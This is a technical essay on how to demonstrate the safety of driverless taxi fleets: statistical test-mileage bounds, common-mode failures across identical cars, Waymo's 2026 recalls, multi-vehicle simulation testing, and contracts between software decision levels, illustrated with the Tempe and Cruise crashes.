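Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer should expect from software that has run for a time t₀ without failing. If the observer has no other information about it, they calculate the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer who has watched a system run without failure should give it an even chance of running that long again without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require observing a billion failure-free hours first. By the same formula, a fleet with a million failure-free test miles has a 21% chance of completing its first week without a failure if it drives 3.8 million miles that week.

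Other evidence adds only limited confidence. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. Mathematical proofs apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining all these sources increases confidence, but they do not expect a dramatic gain.

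Software can be very reliable. Bell's telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. But engineers could tell how reliable the switches were only by watching many copies in service. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

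### Counting evidence from before the road test

Before a driverless car goes on the road, its developers have reviewed the design, checked parts of it mathematically and run simulations. Zhao and colleagues, including Strigini, developed a method they call conservative Bayesian inference, which takes this evidence into account without giving it too much weight.

In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor first assigns a probability to every possible failure rate (the prior distribution), then updates those probabilities with the test results. When failures are very rare, the results provide little information, so the prior largely determines the answer. Assessors seldom have good reasons for every detail of a prior, and may choose one because it makes the mathematics easy.

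Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for only three numbers. The first is a goal ε, the failure rate that the developers were trying to achieve, and the second is the assessor's probability θ that they achieved it. The third is the lowest believable failure rate, which is above zero because even perfect software cannot prevent a tyre from bursting. Many priors fit these numbers, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

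For a claim that the rate is at most p, after n miles without a failure, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly on ε and the rest just above p. Each mile without a failure is slightly more probable if the rate is ε than if it is p, so the odds in favour of the claim grow with distance:

odds after driving = θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

In the main example, p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and ε is a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident that the developers met the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the odds must rise by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death, about a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds must rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

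If the assessor starts at 50%, the formula gives 273 million miles, almost the same as the 3/r rule. In this example, the method reduces the driving needed only for someone who already thinks the car is more likely than not to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. Someone who is 95% sure of that before the test doesn't need any test driving.

So most of the saving depends on how well the assessor can justify θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest first asking what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults. They put most hope in simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by established methods even if the main driving software is a neural network. Failure-free simulation can raise θ further.

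In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini himself discussed how often intensive and expensive safety analyses, meant to show that accidents are improbable enough for a system to go into operation, turn out to be wrong. If such analyses are often wrong for conventional systems, a θ of 90% for a new kind of car looks generous.

The method can also require more driving than RAND's. No number of miles without a death can support a claim that the rate is below ε, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in a lower rate. Deaths during the test also raise the mileage required. If 43 people die, showing that the car is 20% safer than human drivers takes 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion by RAND's method. Zhao and colleagues defend the difference as a consequence of leaving out optimistic assumptions.

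### Updates and new cities

Every figure so far assumes that the software and the driving conditions stay the same throughout the test. Zhao and colleagues note that developers usually update their cars during road testing. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. The only way they know to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair.

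Suppose a developer with a fleet of Waymo's size released new software every quarter and counted only the miles driven by the current version. Each version would drive 50 million miles. Even with no deaths, the 3/r rule would support only a claim of at most 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

Discarding all the old version's miles is too strict when an update changes little. Zhao and colleagues therefore extend their method to include φ, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show at 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If φ is 100%, this result also applies to the new version, which needs no test. If φ is 99%, the new version has to drive about 19 million miles without a death, and if φ is 80%, about 170 million,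 well over twice what the old version needed.

The last figure reflects the assessor's less direct confidence in the new version, even though that version seems to start with an advantage. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version was a hundred times safer than human drivers, but has only an 80% belief that the new one is no worse than the old one.

Past a certain point, each additional mile that the old version drove safely increases the testing the new one needs. The assessor's 20% doubt includes the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one just misses the target. A very long clean record makes it more probable that the old version was almost perfect, which also makes this case more probable. The effect results from always choosing the least favourable prior, and an assessor who knew more about what the update changed could rule out such a case.

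Developers can keep more of their old evidence if the safety subsystem stays the same and prevents most accidents whatever the driving software does. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may justify treating the failure rate as roughly constant, but only as a first approximation, because retraining the driving software changes which mistakes the safety subsystem must catch.

New operating domains raise the same problem, and Zhao and colleagues use the same calculation for a car that moves to another city. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from five cities. Its service reached 13 metropolitan areas with launches in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026 (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*).

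Moving a fleet to a new city can greatly change how often it fails. Suppose a defect causes one failure per 100,000 miles of driving in snow and none otherwise. In warm cities, where one mile in 10,000 is snowy, the defect causes one failure per billion miles. In a city where 5% of miles are snowy, it causes one per 2 million miles, or 500 times as many. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to describe the demands of an environment well enough to carry reliability figures from one to another. Testers could easily do this for the snow defect, but only if they already suspected that snow mattered and had recorded how many of their miles were snowy.

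## Identical copies: shared defects and interactions

The snow defect would also cause most of its failures on the same few days, because snow falls on every car in a city at once and every car runs the same software. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many copies fail from the same cause. The calculations for the taxi fleet have treated failures as independent, which gives the right average number of failures but not how many happen at the same time.

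Knight and Leveson found that even separately written programs tend to fail together. Copies of a single program are the extreme case because they share every defect. Whether they fail at the same time depends on what triggers the defect. Among cars running the same program, a power cut would trigger it in all of them within minutes, whereas a rare arrangement of parked vans would trigger it in one car at a time, perhaps weeks apart, so the failures would look independent.

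### Two fleets with the same average failure rate

Two hypothetical fleets each have 4,000 driverless taxis in one large city. In both, each taxi gets stuck in the road on one day in 1,000, so each fleet averages four stuck taxis a day. In the first fleet, the taxis get stuck independently. In the second, they get stuck only when a power cut puts out the traffic lights, which happens on one day in 1,000 and stops all 4,000 taxis. The table also includes a case in between.

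| How taxis get stuck | Average per day | Worst day in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4 | about 13 |
| A shared condition on one day in 100 stops a tenth of them | 4 | about 440 |
| A shared condition on one day in 1,000 stops all of them | 4 | 4,000 |

A few tow trucks can remove 13 stuck taxis, but 4,000 stuck taxis would block streets across the city, including those that tow trucks and ambulances need.

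Small tests are bad at revealing this difference. If each of N taxis gets stuck on a given day with probability p, the standard deviation of the daily number (its typical distance from the average) is

√( N·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)ρ] )

where ρ is the correlation between any two taxis. It is 0 if they get stuck independently and 1 if they always get stuck together. For the 4,000 taxis, the standard deviation is 2 when ρ is 0 and 126 when ρ is 1. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it from 2 to about 13. In a trial with ten taxis, the same correlation raises the standard deviation by just 4%, which nobody would notice.

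A larger fleet doesn't provide evidence about shared conditions any faster. By the 3/r rule, it takes about 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without a mass stoppage to show with 95% confidence that one happens on at most one day in 1,000. This is true whether the city has ten taxis or 4,000, because they all operate on the same days. Testers can simulate a power cut much sooner, but only if they think to test for one.

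### Waymo's closed-lane failures in 2026

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in late 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned freeway roadworks, and on 19 April the same thing happened five times. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how its cars and staff dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks.

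These details come from Waymo's own account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo said the May failures may have happened because the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards or because it did not recognise the roadworks.

The 13 events happened on only three days. If cars had made such mistakes independently at the same average rate over those 38 days, a day with seven would occur about once in 34,000 years. The filing also mentions other events without counting them, and including them would make the clustering less extreme. Even so, seven cars in one region on one day probably shared a trigger, such as the way a road crew had set out its cones.

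Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. In the United States, correcting a safety defect counts as a recall even if the remedy is a software update. The recall covered all 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could use freeways without a driver. Recall filings include an estimate of the percentage of recalled vehicles that have the defect. This percentage can be small when the defect is a badly made part, but Waymo put it at 100%.

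The new software was better at recognising roadworks, gave them priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might already be inside a work zone. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The return was gradual, and on 29 July *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described it as starting.

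Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents described by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The eight presumably include three cars that entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, which Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* dates to 5 November. On 6 November, Waymo adjusted where its cars could drive to reduce the risk. Three more incidents followed on 9 November, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*

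On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It also cited a car that had tried to pass police vehicles while they were deliberately slowing traffic. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problems (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended all driverless freeway trips, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

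Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents involving closed lanes and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reported that the cars were still off the freeways on 30 November.

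These failures were rare enough that a long road test could have missed them. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo's fleet would have driven about 22 million miles in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, or 2 million for each of the 11 incidents. If incidents were independent, there would have been about a 60% chance of none occurring in a million-mile test on the same mix of roads. The rate per freeway mile was higher, because only some of the driving was on freeways.

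Clubic, citing an interview with The Verge, reports that Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Waymo's cars have had trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since the company switched to software that learns from examples instead of following engineers' rules. Such software can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual setting. Koopman is an outsider, but if he is right, this would help explain why one update did not end the problem. Ramp signs in Phoenix and cones near San Francisco look different, and a correction for the closures that engineers have seen may not cover the next layout.

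### A flooded road and a power cut

A single event can reveal a defect in thousands of cars. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down, and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on 6 May, Waymo states that on faster roads its cars may slow but not stop in this situation. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

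The car's software detected the water but responded to it incorrectly. A test that scored only detection would have counted this as a success.

A storm endangers only the cars on the few streets where the water is deep enough to trigger the defect, but a power cut can affect a whole city. In San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars halted at once during a power cut, an episode that CBS News includes among the company's difficulties. Stopping is usually safer than driving into floodwater, and it is a sensible response when one car on a quiet street cannot determine how to proceed. When many cars stop at once, they can block the roads for everyone else, which a test of one car would not reveal.

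### Failures that arise only when copies meet

A trial with ten driverless cars in a city has 45 possible pairs of cars. Waymo has more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), so there are about 500,000 possible pairs. With 100 times as many cars in the same area, each car meets copies of itself about 100 times as often per mile. Failures caused by these meetings therefore become more frequent per mile as the fleet grows, but the calculations for road tests assume a constant failure rate.

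The same newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet there grew. Any extra crashes between copies have so far been too few to reverse that improvement.

One failure of this kind is deadlock, in which each car waits for another and none can move. If four driverless taxis reach a four-way stop at the same moment and each gives way to the car on its right, all four wait. Human drivers would solve this by waving or edging forward. Identical taxis that all edge forward after three seconds will start together, detect the others moving, and stop again.

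Two taxis that block each other stay stuck if they always make the same choice. Randomness can break the deadlock. If each taxi tosses a coin every few seconds to decide whether to go, each round has a 50% chance of sending exactly one, and the chance that they are still stuck after five rounds is about 3%.

Cars can also mispredict each other. Consider two cars travelling side by side, and let e be the difference between the actual gap and the gap they both want. Each car moves sideways to remove a fraction g of this error, expecting the other to hold its course. The result depends on whether the other car does:

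e(next) = (1 − g)·e, beside a car that holds its course

e(next) = (1 − 2g)·e, beside a copy that makes the same correction

With g = 1.2, the software overcorrects slightly, but beside a car that holds its course, the error still shrinks to a fifth of its size at each decision. Beside a copy, the same error grows by 40% at each decision, and the cars are alternately too close and too far apart. A test with one car is stable for any g between 0 and 2, but a pair of copies is stable only if g is between 0 and 1.

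Copies on different streets can still interfere with each other if they share remote assistance staff, who advise cars in situations their software can't resolve. Suppose 4,000 taxis each request help once every ten hours, at random times, and an average answer takes one minute. With ten staff, the average wait is about three seconds. Then a power cut causes 500 taxis to request help at once. If each asks only once, the queue takes two and a half hours to clear, because ordinary requests keep arriving. If each meets another dark traffic light every five minutes and asks again, those taxis make 100 requests a minute, ten times what the staff can answer.

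A manager who set staffing by the average number of requests would have no warning of this. Delay also matters more at higher speeds. A car at 100 km/h travels almost 280 metres during a ten-second wait, so it may have to act before help arrives. Waymo's June remedy included more remote assistance for cars that enter freeway roadworks.

### Testing several autonomous vehicles together

Most simulation tests involve one autonomous vehicle and surrounding traffic that follows a script or a simple model. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) give an example of what these tests can miss. An autonomous car avoids a scripted car, but when they replace the scripted car with a second autonomous one that has the same start and destination, the two collide.

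The testing tool EVITA looks for situations in which several autonomous vehicles affect each other. Each scenario gives the vehicles' starting positions, speeds and destinations and, on maps with traffic lights, the lights' timing. EVITA runs a small set of random scenarios, keeps the most promising, and combines and alters them to produce new ones. It favours scenarios with many interactions, with kinds of interaction that earlier scenarios lacked, and with few vehicles. It counts an interaction when a vehicle changes its planned path and something nearby, such as another vehicle or a red light, is a likely reason.

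Cavaleri and colleagues tested FrenetiX, an open-source program that plans a car's path, on five maps of highways and suburban roads with two to eight vehicles. They also tested Apollo, an open-source industrial driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, on a city block in Sunnyvale, California, with two to five vehicles. They compared EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier tool that also uses several autonomous vehicles but searches directly for collisions and traffic violations. They repeated each experiment ten times.

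With FrenetiX, EVITA produced more interactions and more kinds of collision on every map, and more collisions in total on all but one. Cavaleri and colleagues classify collisions by the part of the car hit, the relative speed and the angle. With Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, compared with 30 collisions of 4 kinds for DoppelTest. It also found more cases of speeding and running red lights. Most collisions in both sets of experiments happened at relative speeds of around 10 to 20 km/h, and many were failed overtaking manoeuvres.

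With FrenetiX, most of EVITA's scenarios needed only two to four vehicles, while most of DoppelTest's needed five or more. Simpler scenarios are easier for an engineer to diagnose. EVITA is also quick, taking about 30 seconds to produce a FrenetiX scenario and about 90 seconds to produce an Apollo one.

Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. Their FrenetiX results fit this conclusion, but their Apollo results do not fit it well. On Apollo, DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions than EVITA but far fewer kinds of collision. Something else about EVITA's scenarios may have helped it produce more kinds.

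The experiment also doesn't measure how many failures a test with only one autonomous vehicle would miss, because both tools use several. Researchers could find out by rerunning each collision with all but one of the vehicles following a script and counting how many collisions disappear. The results come from two open-source systems in simulation, so they don't show how often such collisions would happen between commercial taxis. The study does show that a computer can find many failures among interacting copies in a few hours, before a company has put enough cars on the road for them to meet often.

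### A correction reaches every copy too

When Waymo corrects its software, every car gets the correction, whereas a human driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving. On 20 April, the day its car entered the floodwater, Waymo changed the maps and weather rules of all 3,791 vehicles, which stopped them from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo owns the cars, so no private owner could ignore the recall. Installing the June roadworks software across the fleet took 13 days.

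This can prevent many failures. In the earlier example, a defect that causes one failure per 10 million miles would cause one in Waymo's fleet about every 18 days. If engineers notice the first failure and correct every car within 13 days, they can expect fewer than one further failure. By contrast, if 4,000 human drivers had the same bad habit and each learned only from their own mistakes, the habit could cause thousands of failures before they all gave it up.

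The advantage depends on noticing the first failure, finding its cause and correcting it successfully. In the roadworks case, diagnosis took longer than installation, and 42 days passed between the Bay Area incidents and the last car's update. California's regulator noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo's cars still entered flooded streets after the flood restrictions, so in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas. Most of the violations in a federal inquiry into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses also came after the company said it had deployed a fix.

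A company could limit common-mode failures by running different software in different cars. If half the fleet ran a second program with different defects, a defect in one program could stop only half the cars. But each program would have its own failures and need its own test miles. The programs would also have to differ in the parts where a shared defect could cause failures. Waymo's flood recall and its November freeway recall each covered two generations of its driving system.

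Sending the same change to every copy can also spread a mistake. When Knight Capital tried to fix one server that was sending runaway orders, the change made all eight servers send them.

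## Several decision levels: failures between them and contracts to prevent them

An update usually changes one part of a car's software, and the other parts still have to work with it. In a driverless taxi, the parts belong to several decision levels, which pass instructions down and reports up.

### What passes between levels

The table shows one plausible arrangement for the taxi.

| Level | How often it decides | What it passes down | What it passes up |
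|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | every few minutes | a mode, such as "carry a passenger", and a route | progress, or a request to cancel the trip |
| Manoeuvre | every few seconds | a task, such as "overtake the van" | "done", or "the road is blocked" |
| Trajectory | twice a second | a path and speed for the next few seconds | "no safe path" |
| Controller | ten times a second | steering and braking commands | actual position and speed, and faults |

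The perception software interprets the sensor signals and supplies the results to all four levels, which make decisions at different rates. If the manoeuvre level reviews its choice every three seconds, the controller issues 30 commands between reviews, and the situation that justified the manoeuvre may no longer exist after the first few. The system must therefore allow the lower levels to depart from an instruction and notify the upper levels when they do.

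A report is more useful if it shows how far the receiver can trust it. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) describes a controller for a driverless freight train. A control centre sends the train a maximum speed and how far along the track it may go, and the train sends back its estimated position. Every 0.1 seconds, the controller combines four estimates of that position, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. If their average confidence falls below 0.9, the controller slows the train to 8 metres per second, from a typical maximum of 22. It could not make this adjustment if the estimates came without confidence values.

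Suppose the taxi has 5 mission modes, 12 manoeuvres and 1,000 types of trajectory. Testing each separately takes 5 + 12 + 1,000 = 1,017 tests, but they form 5 × 12 × 1,000 = 60,000 combinations. A computer simulating one combination a minute would need about six weeks, which is still manageable. The order of events is harder to cover, because what the software retains from one manoeuvre can affect the next. Ten manoeuvres in a row can occur in 12¹⁰ sequences, or about 62 billion.

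Testers could also test each pair of neighbouring levels together, which takes 5 × 12 + 12 × 1,000 = 12,060 tests. This is enough only if the mission mode affects the trajectory solely through the choice of manoeuvre. If the taxi also brakes more gently with a passenger on board, the mode affects the trajectory directly, and the 12,060 tests could miss a resulting failure.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

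An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the car's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. Over the next four seconds, the software repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still, and that a vehicle or bicycle, once tracked for a moment, would continue along the lane next to the car's. She was walking across that lane towards the car's path. The design also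 made no allowance for pedestrians who cross a road away from a crossing.

With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that she would be in the car's lane and that the car could no longer steer around her. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. Then, 0.2 seconds before the impact, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. Uber's engineers had ruled out full braking unless it could prevent a collision entirely, and relied on the human operator in all other cases.

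The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Its timeline supports interpreting the crash as a failure between levels, although the NTSB did not classify it that way. Perception had detected a solid object early enough. To brake, the planning software needed to know where the object was heading, which successive positions would have shown whatever the object was. The software discarded those positions because the object's label changed, even though the change did not affect them.

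The braking delay made this worse. It was a reasonable precaution if perception recognised hazards well over a second before the last chance to brake and the operator was watching, but neither condition held that night. A tester who checked the delay with a steadily tracked obstacle would have found nothing wrong. Scoring the labels image by image would have exposed the wrong labels, but not the fact that each change of label erased the record of the pedestrian's movement.

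Uber later removed the delay and changed how the software tracked objects. According to the NTSB, Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash and found that the revised software would have started braking about four seconds before the impact.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

On Market Street in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. With the pedestrian still underneath, it moved off to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She was seriously injured.

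Cruise explained the second movement in a recall report to NHTSA in November 2023. The collision detection software had mistaken a frontal impact for one from the side. Cruise's cars were supposed to stay where they were after some collisions and pull over out of traffic after others. Because the software misclassified the impact, the car tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

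Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to reconstruct the crash, found in 2024 that one of the car's cameras had the pedestrian's legs in view, but the software had not kept track of her. When the car detected that its wheels were turning unevenly, its controller reported a fault, which ended the manoeuvre and stopped the car for good. The fault report did not indicate that a person was under the car.

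This crash also began with an error inside one part, when the collision software misidentified the type of impact. The error was so harmful because the choice of manoeuvre depended on it. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or touching it, and even a correct report of "side impact" does not show that. A test of the pull-over manoeuvre would normally start with an empty road around the car and would pass.

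Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay stopped after more kinds of collision. The company estimated that, before the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a one-million-mile road test would have had a 90% to 99% chance of not encountering one.

### A police officer out of sight

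Waymo filed a second recall on the same day in November 2026 as its recall over closed freeway lanes. It concerned junctions where police officers or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times reported that the second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer until something briefly hid the officer from view.

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an article on a car-enthusiast site, adds detail from the recall filing. On 8 May 2026, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

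A Waymo crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably describes the same collision, although the public version omits the day. It places the crash in Austin, Texas, at 10:01 one morning in May. The Waymo car stopped at a junction where officers were directing traffic and entered once the cross traffic had cleared. Another car, which an officer had directed in from the side, then hit the Waymo car. The report gives a speed of 8 mph and lists no injuries, but both cars were towed.

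These accounts don't identify which part of the software failed, so any explanation in terms of levels is an interpretation. An officer's signal to stop is an instruction about the manoeuvre and applies until the officer changes it, whereas perception reports what the sensors detect now. If the manoeuvre level kept the instruction only while perception detected the officer, the car would behave as the recall describes, and each part could still pass its own tests. The crash report also fits a simpler explanation involving a failure of perception alone, in which the software never recognised the signal and stopped only because of the cross traffic.

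Waymo began updating the cars in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and finished on 6 November. An earlier recall also involved cars that moved off too soon. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo states that cars which had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The same report mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. If one of those features prompted the cars to move, two sensible rules conflicted and the software followed the wrong one.

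### Contracts between levels

In each of these accidents, one part of the software relied on something that another part did not provide. A contract records such dependencies by stating what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

Two components fit together only if the guarantees of the first imply the assumptions of the second. A planner that guarantees never to request braking harder than 6 m/s² can work with a controller that assumes requests of at most 7 m/s², but not with one that assumes at most 5. Engineers can check this on paper before building either component.

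Suppose the taxi is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and its planner and controller have these contracts:

- The planner assumes that the car follows the planned path and speed to within half a metre. It guarantees a plan that stops the car before any obstacle without braking harder than 6 m/s².
- The controller assumes that nobody asks it to brake harder than 6 m/s². It guarantees to follow the plan to within half a metre.

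The guarantees and assumptions match. The braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 6 m/s² it is 16 metres, so the planner starts braking that far before its intended stopping point. In simulation the planner never exceeds the limit, and on a dry track the controller stops the vehicle within half a metre of the intended point.

The controller's guarantee also depends on the road's grip, a condition missing from its contract. The maximum deceleration is μg, where g is 9.8 m/s² and μ is the grip between tyres and road, roughly 0.8 on dry asphalt. Braking at 6 m/s² takes a grip of at least 0.61. On packed snow with a grip of 0.3, the taxi can manage only 2.9 m/s² and needs about 33 metres to stop. It passes the intended stopping point still travelling at 36 km/h, although the planner kept to its limit and the controller braked as hard as the road allowed.

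To repair the contract, the engineers add "the grip is at least 0.61" to the controller's assumptions, and some other component then has to guarantee it. One option is a grip estimator that uses wheel slip, temperature and weather reports. If the estimator can guarantee only 0.3, the planner has to reduce its limit to 2.9 m/s² and its speed to 35 km/h to stop within the same 16 metres.

A dry road can break the contract too. Tyres use the same grip for braking and steering, so the two accelerations have to satisfy

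braking² + cornering² ≤ (μg)²

With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the tires can provide a total acceleration of about 7.8 m/s². The car can brake at 6 m/s² or swerve at 6 m/s², but doing both at once requires about 8.5 m/s². If separate contracts allow 6 m/s² for braking and 6 m/s² for steering, each contract can pass its own test, but the car will skid if it has to brake and swerve that hard at the same time.

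The dependence in the example is circular, because the planner relies on the controller to follow its plan, and the controller relies on the planner to produce a plan it can follow. The reasoning is still valid if the engineers take it one step at a time. The car starts on its planned path, so the controller can follow the first plan. Following it keeps the car close enough to the path for the controller to follow the second plan, and so on. The argument fails if each component depends on the other at the same instant, because neither has yet established anything the other can rely on.

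For fleets with frequent updates, the most valuable result of using contracts may be a rule for replacing components. A new component can replace an old one without disturbing the rest if it assumes no more and guarantees no less than the old one. Testers then only need to test the new component against its contract. This would avoid much of the driving that Zhao and colleagues' method requires after an update, but only if the contract lists everything the other components rely on. If the contract doesn't specify timing, for example, a new controller could meet it but brake 0.1 seconds later than the old one and cause a crash.

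Perception is the hardest part to put under contract. No one can prove that a neural network will detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, so its contract has to guarantee a failure rate instead. If a taxi depends on four guarantees, and each fails on at most one trip in 10,000, then at most four trips in 10,000 involve a failure, whether or not the failures are independent. But by the 3/r rule, it takes 30,000 trips without a failure to show one such rate with 95% confidence, and the rate may not hold in another city.

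### Dividing a test into smaller ones

When a contract is complete, testers can examine components separately and then reason about the whole. Eder and colleagues propose starting with complete test suites for individual modules. A test suite is complete if every correct program passes every test and every faulty program fails at least one. Such suites are possible only under certain conditions, such as a limit on the program's number of internal states, which engineers can check by analysing its source code.

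The train controller shows how a finite number of tests can do this. Its inputs, such as position and speed, can take infinitely many values, but its only outputs are accelerate, coast and brake. Engineers group the inputs into classes within which the controller should behave the same way, treat the controller as a machine with finitely many states, and generate a complete suite for that machine. They then replace each class with an actual input, such as a particular position and speed.

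Passing such a suite proves that a module matches its model or its stated requirements, but not that the requirements of different modules fit together. Eder and colleagues therefore add tests of the whole system, many of them in simulation, and measure how thoroughly these tests have covered the models. Their position paper combines existing theories and reports no trial on a real train. The method also needs a reference model or precise requirements, and nobody has either for deciding which images contain a pedestrian.

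Tommaso Dreossi, Alexandre Donzé and Sanjit Seshia dealt with that question differently in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017). Falsification is an automated search for inputs that make a system break a stated requirement. Searching directly through all the images a car's camera might record is infeasible, so they divided the search in two.

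They first simulated a car's emergency braking system without its neural network. In one version they assumed that perception was always right, and in another that it was always wrong. If the car avoids a collision in both versions, a perception error does no harm in that situation. If it crashes in both, perception can't help. They therefore focused on situations where the car avoids a collision only with perfect perception. They searched these for images that the network misread, then checked in the full simulation whether the errors caused a crash.

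The method found such errors in networks that classified images for the braking system. It also separates errors that matter from those that don't, a distinction that a network's overall accuracy doesn't show. But its first step requires a good model of everything except perception, and "always right" and "always wrong" are easy to define only for simple outputs such as "obstacle" or "no obstacle". In Tempe, the sequence of the labels also mattered.

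Testers can divide traffic too. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a car turning left onto a two-lane road with four other cars on it. They gave each car 900 possible states, each a combination of position, speed, lane and turn signal. Two cars have 810,000 joint states, which a computer can examine one by one, but five cars have about 590 trillion.

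They therefore split the scene into four problems, each with the car under test and one of the others. For each, they calculated the probability v(s) that state s will lead to a collision, working backwards from the collisions:

v(s) = Σ p(x | s) · v(s′)

Here x is something the other car might do, such as braking suddenly or signalling a turn, p is its probability, and s′ is the state that follows. The value v is 1 for a collision and 0 for a run that ends safely. A small neural network was then trained on simulations of the whole scene to weight the four answers and a fifth estimate, which it learned from scratch to correct for what the pairs leave out.

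Corso and colleagues used these estimates to steer the simulation and produced a collision in 22.2% of runs, compared with 0.11% for ordinary random simulation. Choosing every action with equal probability produced collisions in 3.3% of runs, but those collisions depended on far less probable behaviour. In one collision they found, a car signalled a turn but drove straight on, and the car under test pulled out in front of it.

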